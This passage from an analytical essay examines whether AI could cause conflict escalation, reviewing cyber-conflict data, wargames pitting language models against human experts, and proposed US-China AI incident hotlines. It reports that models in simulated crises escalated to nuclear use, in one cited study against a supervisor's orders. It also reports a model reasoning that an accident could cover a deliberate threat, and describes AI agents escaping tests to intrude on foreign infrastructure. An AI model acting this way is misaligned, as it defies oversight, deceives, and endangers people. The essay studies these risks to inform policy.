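Studies of past cyber operations find little escalation. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness found cyber conflict in only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states between 2001 and 2011, most of it limited. In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (2023), Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan argue that escalation is rare because serious cyber attacks are a poor way to retaliate quickly and forcefully. Such attacks depend on secrecy and long preparation, and their effects are uncertain and usually limited.

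A cyber attack can even replace a military strike. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off air strikes at the last moment, and American forces attacked Iranian military computers instead, according to press reports. Iran did not respond with a larger attack on American forces that summer.

One reply is that this record is weak evidence about AI agents acting without orders, because it comes from attacks that people planned at human speed. Those attackers chose targets where they thought the victim would tolerate an attack, and they could stop. An agent without orders makes no such political judgement, and a fast one may reach a dangerous target before its owner notices.

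The reply is sound about attackers, but restraint also depends on the victim. NotPetya did enormous damage, and the countries it hit responded with sanctions and criminal charges. A government that can tolerate a deliberate attack that large should find it easier to tolerate an accident, if it believes it was an accident. The case of the teenage hackers in 1998 also supports this conclusion.

A larger number of attacks also raises the risk of an armed clash, even if each attack rarely leads to one. Suppose researchers examined 300 attacks and found that none led to a clash. The true rate could still be as high as about 1%, because at that rate 300 attacks in a row would pass without a clash about one time in twenty. If cheap AI tools led to 10,000 comparable attacks, a 1% rate would mean about 100 clashes. The true rate is probably far lower, and nobody can show that the new attacks will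 be comparable to the old ones. The past record is good evidence about slow attacks on civilian networks but poor evidence about attacks on nuclear command, because hardly any of those are publicly known.

### Does it matter whether AI was used?

Kunertova presented policy specialists and scholars at a closed workshop in Washington with a scenario in which a large swarm of AI-enabled drones made a fast and lethal attack in the Baltic region. The participants ranked seven possible responses by how likely each was to escalate the conflict. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare such as jamming, followed by physical strikes, cyber operations and laser or microwave weapons. They thought economic sanctions were too slow for an immediate response. They considered a nuclear explosion designed to knock out the drones' electronics the least likely response and the most escalatory, and agreed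 that its use over NATO territory would be unacceptable.

The participants concluded that escalation depends on the choice of target, the physical damage and the casualties, not on the use of AI. They even thought enemy troops near the border were more escalatory than an AI-powered swarm. This is a sensible view of an open attack. But the scenario began with a lethal attack, so nobody had to work out whether anything hostile had happened, which is the main question in most of the chains above.

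Kunertova accepts part of this objection. She writes that AI's speed, autonomy and opacity can make inadvertent escalation more likely, even though AI doesn't make an attack more provocative in itself. She also asks whether poisoning an adversary's data would count as an offensive cyber operation. Under a rule based on damage, the answer is awkward, because a poisoned ship classifier does no damage until it mislabels a ship.

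AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) goes further and argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch, because elected leaders would not give up the most important decision of their lives and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. The article cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. It also argues that armed forces need AI to find small moving targets, while nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners have chosen in advance.

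This is persuasive about the launch decision, but the chains of events above need only a person who believes a false warning, not a machine that makes the decision. AI Frontiers largely agrees, and lists misperception among the dangers, along with arms racing and shorter decision times. It reports that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images online and spread them. It also expects new manoeuvring missiles, which some of the same technology makes possible, to cut the time for a nuclear decision from 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten. Leaders under such pressure tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's advisers proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days, and had time to drop them.

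### Experiments with people

Historians have few nuclear crises to study, so researchers also use surveys and wargames, in which players take the roles of leaders in an invented crisis. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked members of the American public how their country should respond to cyber, conventional and nuclear attacks. People were more reluctant to retaliate with force after a cyber attack than after the others, even when the effects were the same. This reassuring result partly contradicts the view in Washington that only an attack's effects matter.

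The result may not carry over to leaders with secret briefings and military advisers. Results can also depend on the method. In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2022) tested whether nuclear weapons tailored for limited use make escalation more likely. Their survey suggested that these weapons do, but the effect was smaller when people played through the crisis in a wargame.

The largest wargame study on cyber attacks and nuclear weapons had 580 players. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, gave some groups a way to disrupt the enemy's nuclear command and told some that their own might be vulnerable. They then compared three ideas:

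- uncertainty about the technology makes people strike first;
- uncertainty makes them hold back;
- certainty makes them attack the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively.

Fear of a weakness in their own systems gave players no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first, which counts against the most alarming version of the entanglement argument. A bigger problem was that players with access to the enemy's systems tended to trust that access too much, which encouraged aggressive campaigns against the enemy's forces. Vulnerable players were also more inclined to automate their response or to authorize lower commanders in advance to decide on one. A state that fears hackers might therefore turn to automation and increase its own risk of an accidental launch.

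Kunertova recommends that NATO allies agree on what would trigger a response and delegate authority in advance, so that they can still act on short deadlines. This may be reasonable for jamming a swarm of drones, but the players' behaviour suggests that governments should be much more careful about doing the same for weapons that can't be recalled.

Other games suggest that people escalate less when a machine is the victim. Kunertova cites a 2022 study by Erik Lin-Greenberg, which found that attacks on large drones were less likely to lead to escalation than attacks on crewed aircraft. Drones and agents may therefore give states a less risky way to show displeasure. But states could also attack each other's machines more often because they expect a milder response.

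### Language models against human experts

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran a wargame with 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams as advisers to the American president. In the scenario, an American aircraft carrier group faced many small vessels of the Chinese maritime militia near Taiwan. In the first move, each team set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the weapon misfired and caused casualties among the militia, and the team had to plan a response.

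The researchers varied the weapon's stated accuracy and the crew's training, but neither significantly affected the experts' choices. Their choices did differ significantly depending on whether China reacted by trying to escalate or to keep things as they were. This fits the view that people respond mainly to what an opponent does rather than to the technology involved.

The team then had three language models simulate the same game, with 80 games for each set-up. Players could choose from 21 actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 did so for 10 and GPT-4o for 9. In the first move, the models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but two of them also used the AI weapon more for automated targeting. GPT-3.5 was generally more confrontational than the other two models.

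In the simulated discussions, the advisers hardly ever disagreed, and making them all pacifists or all "aggressive sociopaths" had no significant effect on the outcome. So although the models often chose the same actions as the experts, they did not reproduce the arguments that might lead a real team to change its mind.

In an earlier experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five language models play countries' military or foreign-policy leaders, while another model described the results of their decisions. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, report that all five escalated significantly early on. Peaceful actions were more common, but most of the models occasionally took violent or nuclear ones, sometimes without warning. The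 models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, now mainly of historical interest. Fujimoto and Benz add that a 2025 study of 12 newer models found similar behaviour, including launching nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and that better reasoning did not prevent it.

### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three more recent models play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced what they meant to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

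The two nuclear columns cover all 14 of each model's appearances, including both sides of its game against itself. The win rates cover only its 12 games against the other models. "Tactical nuclear use" includes every action the game ranked at that level or higher.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | All-out nuclear war | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
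| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% | 0% | 75% |

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games. In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and went no further than nuclear signalling. Neither side in any game chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated 25% of the time.

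All-out nuclear war occurred three times in the games. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that Payne added to imitate accidents. Once a side made nuclear threats, each of its actions had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a series of smaller nuclear strikes in the other, and the rule turned both into all-out war.

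Accidents happened in 86% of the games, and only the side responsible knew they were accidents. That side could explain publicly what had happened, but it could also exploit the confusion. In one case, Claude reasoned that its accident might provide cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. A government whose rival claims an accident therefore has to consider that the claim may be cover for a deliberate act.

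### What the prompts and the scoring do

AI Frontiers writes that the models reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time, but the figure is a share of games, not of decisions. It may also count some threats as nuclear use, because the options ranked above tactical nuclear use include a "Strategic Nuclear Threat" and a "Final Nuclear Warning", neither of which involves firing a weapon. Payne mentions three occasions when a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

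The scoring also favoured escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more severe action generally gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was bigger. A side that gained enough territory won outright. Both sides lost forces in heavy fighting, but a side that made a concession while its opponent attacked would lose ground. Payne suggests that the models avoided concessions because of their training or because of reputational concerns. The scoring may be a simpler explanation, although the models were not given the numerical values of the actions.

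Some of the prompts also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, the briefing told each side that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated would face total annihilation. Another warned of the regime's destruction and said that "all options must be considered". A model that uses nuclear weapons after such a briefing may only be following the scenario it was given.

Prompts can also have effects that nobody intended. Lamparth and colleagues compared briefings with and without the president's priorities of protecting American lives, limiting damage to the ships and avoiding escalation. GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included these priorities. Better wording can help, however. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple, non-technical changes greatly reduced escalation in a wargame based on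 an earlier study's design.

None of these games had real stakes. Wargames with people don't either, but human players bring a lifelong fear of nuclear war, and many have careers to protect. A language model can draw only on text, and much of what people have written about nuclear crises is strategic theory or fiction in which the crisis gets worse. The 95% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a real crisis would turn nuclear, even if AI advised both sides.

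Payne also found that GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of its appearances without a deadline and in all of its appearances with one. The scoring was the same in both sets of games, so it can't explain the difference. The deadline may not be the whole cause, though, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. A ministry that tested a model on slow crises and found it cautious could be badly wrong about what it would advise in a fast one.

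These games tested people alone or models alone. In a real crisis, a model is more likely to serve as an adviser, writing a summary that an official reads before briefing a minister. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* asks governments and funders to pay for experiments on how AI influences people making hard decisions. Such experiments could test whether officials with only a few minutes left still follow a model's advice when they know that it may be wrong or that someone may have tampered with its data.

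## Warning channels and agreements between states

A government that finds an intruder in its power grid can ask the suspected state for an explanation, and a state whose AI system has gone wrong can warn other states before they ask. If a company's AI agent escaped from a test and got into the computers of a port in a neighbouring country, the company's government would want to stop its neighbour from treating this as an attack.

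Its warning has to reach someone who can hold back a response, ideally within minutes, rather than sit unread in a public inbox as OpenAI's email to Services Australia did. The message should identify the agent by its model, operator, accounts and network addresses, so that the port's engineers can find its activity in their logs. It should also list what the agent touched, because an intruder in the payroll files is much less alarming than one in the crane controls, and include evidence that the neighbour can check without trusting the sender.

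In the first hour, the sender may not know most of this. BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* describes a proposal by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University for a US-China military hotline, which the two governments could use to clarify whether an act was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last option is useful because a government that calls an act accidental before investigating may have to retract the claim, which would make its next one harder to believe.

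### Why calling it an accident isn't enough

A guilty state would also call its attack an accident. The neighbour can weigh the message with much the same formula as an alarm:

odds of an accident after the message = odds before × a/g

Here a is the chance that a state would send such a message after a real accident, and g is the chance that it would send the same message after a deliberate attack. Almost any state would say "accident" in both cases, so a/g is close to 1 and the message alone is very weak evidence that the incident was an accident.

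Evidence is more persuasive when it is hard to fake. Suppose the neighbour thinks there is a 25% chance of an accident, and the sender hands over logs that match the port's own. If an innocent state could do this 80% of the time and a guilty one 10%, the odds of an accident rise eightfold, which raises the chance to 73%. If the logs don't arrive, the chance falls to about 7%. A company that takes weeks to release its records could therefore make its innocent government look guilty.

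Early notice of an intrusion is persuasive evidence that it wasn't espionage, because a spy has little reason to report an intrusion that the victim hasn't found. The notice loses most of its value once the victim has found the intruder, as Hugging Face had before OpenAI recognised the agents as its own.

Logs are more convincing if the sender could not have rewritten them after the incident. A developer could send a short fingerprint of each day's logs to an outside body. Logs changed later would no longer match the fingerprint. A state that planned an attack could still prepare false logs in advance.

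The sender can also halt the system visibly. If it announces that the agent will stop at 14:20 and the intrusion ends then, the neighbour learns that the sender controls the agent now, but not that the sender had lost control before. Handing over the stolen passwords and hidden entry points too would be more convincing, since a spy would want to keep them. The neighbour can then lock the agent out even if it doesn't believe the sender's explanation.

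### What Trump and Xi agreed in September

In May 2026, after President Trump's state visit to China, the Chinese government confirmed that it would hold a formal dialogue on AI with the United States (South China Morning Post, 2026). In September, after incidents with runaway AI agents over the summer, American officials proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel when they met in Washington that month.

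The two governments' texts are nearly the same. The White House fact sheet, quoted in Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, announces a dialogue on "risks and benefits related to SI" and a communication channel for "SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese foreign ministry's version, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, uses "AI" in both places. The difference could matter if "super intelligence" covers only the most advanced models, because the Chinese wording would then cover a simple ship classifier that mistakes a ferry for a frigate, but the American wording would not.

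Neither text defines what counts as an incident. Stephen Wu, an investment-fund founder quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would qualify. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would tell the other. By mid-November the governments had not said publicly who would answer messages on the channel or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

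The threshold for an alert is hard to set. If every case like the ones OpenAI has disclosed triggered an alert, the officers on duty might ignore them, as pilots may with false terrain warnings. If only catastrophes counted, most alerts would come too late. One solution would be to set the threshold by target, so that any unauthorised entry into a power grid, waterworks or military network required an alert, however little damage it did.

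### The meeting in Shenzhen

The leaders met again at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Beforehand, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he described the channel as a direct way for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents.

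On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, so the only public version is Bessent's. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that "no major military operation" should start without a person. The second wording would not cover a patrol drone's warning shot and perhaps most hacking. "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe an officer who approves each attack or one who only watches a screen.

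Trump, Xi and President Putin also issued a joint declaration on 19 November. It promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but sets no date, and Putin said that nobody would have to comply with its decisions, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war as subjects, but not AI. Trump did say that he and Xi thought guardrails for AI were good. By the end of November, neither the United States nor China appears to have announced an opening date for the incident channel. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

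### LaRoche's case for a hotline, and the doubts

Three days before the APEC summit began, the researcher Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that an AI hotline could be "a step in the right direction". If AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, he wrote, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. He cited Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of crisis communication. But he thinks the United States and China have no shared criteria for sending a warning and no common understanding of how to respond to one, so they could still mistake a technical fault for an attack.

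Stella Biderman, who runs the AI research group EleutherAI, said people would have considered the Hugging Face attack cyberwarfare if the model had been Chinese. Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*, which quotes her, describes a hypothetical in which a group uses an AI agent to cause a power cut in the United States and hawks in Washington blame China. China would then need to call Washington to deny responsibility for an agent it knew nothing about.

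The idea predates the 2026 incidents. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (christian.r, 2024) describes two hypothetical cases. In the first, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea. In the second, an AI system in a third country starts gathering money and trying to access critical infrastructure. The two governments might have only minutes to work together on the second case, though neither would have caused it.

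Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, sees a more basic problem, which is that AI companies have the information governments would need to share. The usual model for such a channel is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987, which exchange notices under arms-control treaties around the clock. Each government reports on its own missiles, so it already knows the facts. By contrast, some of the recent intrusions came to light only because AI companies reported them. Al-Sayed calls such a channel pointless unless governments also regulate the developers. She is right about who has the information, but "pointless" is too strong. A government that knows nothing yet can still say that it ordered no attack and has told its companies to check. It would have little evidence to offer until they answered, which makes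 a legal duty to report incidents quickly more valuable.

Other critics distrust China or question the purpose of cooperation. Matthew Kroenig, in a *Foreign Policy* article listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *WORLD ROUNDUP Trump’s Axis of Ignorance*, calls cooperation with China on AI control a fantasy and urges Washington to push ahead until it can trust Beijing. His objection is stronger against limits on AI than against a warning channel, because a government can act on a distrusted rival's warning if it can check it. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, supports dialogue but says it must not "drift toward global governance".

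A channel also fails if one side does not answer. China has tended to suspend military contacts to show displeasure, so a link with it is most likely to go unanswered when relations are at their worst. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although their ministries had opened a telephone link in 2008. In November 2025 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the two countries would set up military channels to defuse problems, according to 24.hu's *Katonai forródrótot hoznak létre az USA és Kína hadseregei között* (2025).

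### What earlier arrangements achieved

During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a long message from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took almost twelve hours to reach Washington in readable form. The two governments opened a direct teletype line the next year. It carried text rather than speech because leaders might misunderstand each other in a hurried conversation. Operators tested the line every hour.

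The hotline between Washington and Moscow worked well for explaining actions that the other side could see. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship to investigate, so that Soviet commanders wouldn't mistake them for an attack on Egypt. But leaders could still send false messages over it. When President Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, a claim Carter publicly called false.

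The US-Soviet accident agreement of September 1971 came closest to what an AI channel would need. Each side promised to report at once any accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and risk starting a war. The state that owned the weapon also had to try to disable or destroy it, much as a state might have to halt a runaway AI agent. Both sides also had to report signs of interference with their missile-warning systems if it could create a risk of nuclear war. A similar clause could cover false data in those systems today. The agreement's effect is hard to judge because the public record shows no clear case in which it stopped a crisis. In November 1979 Brezhnev complained to Carter about a false alarm at NORAD days earlier, so the agreement evidently hadn't ended Soviet worries about such errors.

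The May 1972 agreement on incidents at sea has a better reputation. American and Soviet captains had been risking collisions to make each other give way. The agreement required them to keep clear of each other's formations and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles, and the two navies met every year to go over complaints. American naval officers credited it with a marked fall in dangerous encounters, although relations were also improving at the time. It didn't stop deliberate acts. In February 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea because the two governments disagreed about the right to sail there.

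Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats the new US-China channel as a confidence-building measure of this kind, voluntary and without enforcement or verification. The naval agreement needed no inspectors because each crew could see what the other ship was doing. In a dispute over an intrusion, each government has only its own logs, so the two will have to exchange some of them to see what the other did.

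For hacking, the closest precedent is a set of links that the United States and Russia agreed in June 2013. Their computer emergency teams would exchange data on malicious software, their risk reduction centres would carry questions about cyber incidents, and a secure telephone line would connect a White House official with one at Russia's Security Council. These links couldn't ensure a prompt or truthful answer. On 31 October 2016 President Obama used the centres to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. According to press accounts, Russia replied about a week later, after the vote, and denied everything.

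### Promises about conduct

States can also promise not to take actions that they would otherwise have to explain to each other. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A speaker on Lawfare, a site on law and national security, said that as far as anyone knew, Trump had not rescinded this. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar pledge in 2022. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that AI in nuclear systems may offer more room for agreement than other nuclear issues, now that the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons has expired.

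The statement covers the decision to launch, but not the warning that prompts a president to make it. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes two proposals that go further. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words for very different amounts of automation. Neither government has adopted these ideas.

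Broader declarations on military AI have more members but include fewer of the states that matter most. Under the American declaration of 2023, member states should test their systems, train operators and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The separate REAIM summits on responsible military AI have each produced a new text.

| Promise | Who has joined | What outsiders could check |
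|---|---|---|
| UN norm against damaging critical infrastructure, 2015 | All UN members, by consensus | The damage, but often not the culprit |
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | The United States and China | Published procedures, but not the software |
| American declaration on military AI, 2023 | Nearly 60 states, but not China or Russia | Published rules and reviews |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, 2024 | About 60 states, including the United States but not China | Published rules and reviews |
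| REAIM text, A Coruña, 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries attending, but neither the United States nor China | Published rules and reviews |

Compliance is difficult to check because software looks the same from outside whether or not a person has to approve its actions. An inspector could count missiles, but an army could change a software setting an hour after an inspector had read it. Member states could publish their rules for human approval, explain their accidents and let foreign officers watch exercises, though these measures would reveal careless states more reliably than dishonest ones.

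The most relevant norm for ports, grids and waterworks in peacetime is the UN norm that states should not carry out or knowingly support cyber activity that breaks international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure. In December 2015, the General Assembly called on all members to follow it. The same month, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. The norm is voluntary and has done more to give governments a shared standard for complaints than to restrain attackers.

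It also covers only intentional damage, so a runaway agent that shut down a foreign waterworks by accident would probably not breach it. A companion norm asks states not to knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful cyber acts. A government can honestly say it knew nothing about an agent running in one of its data centres until a neighbour uses the warning channel to send the agent's network address and the time of the intrusion. This could give a government that doesn't want to act a reason to leave the channel's rules vague.
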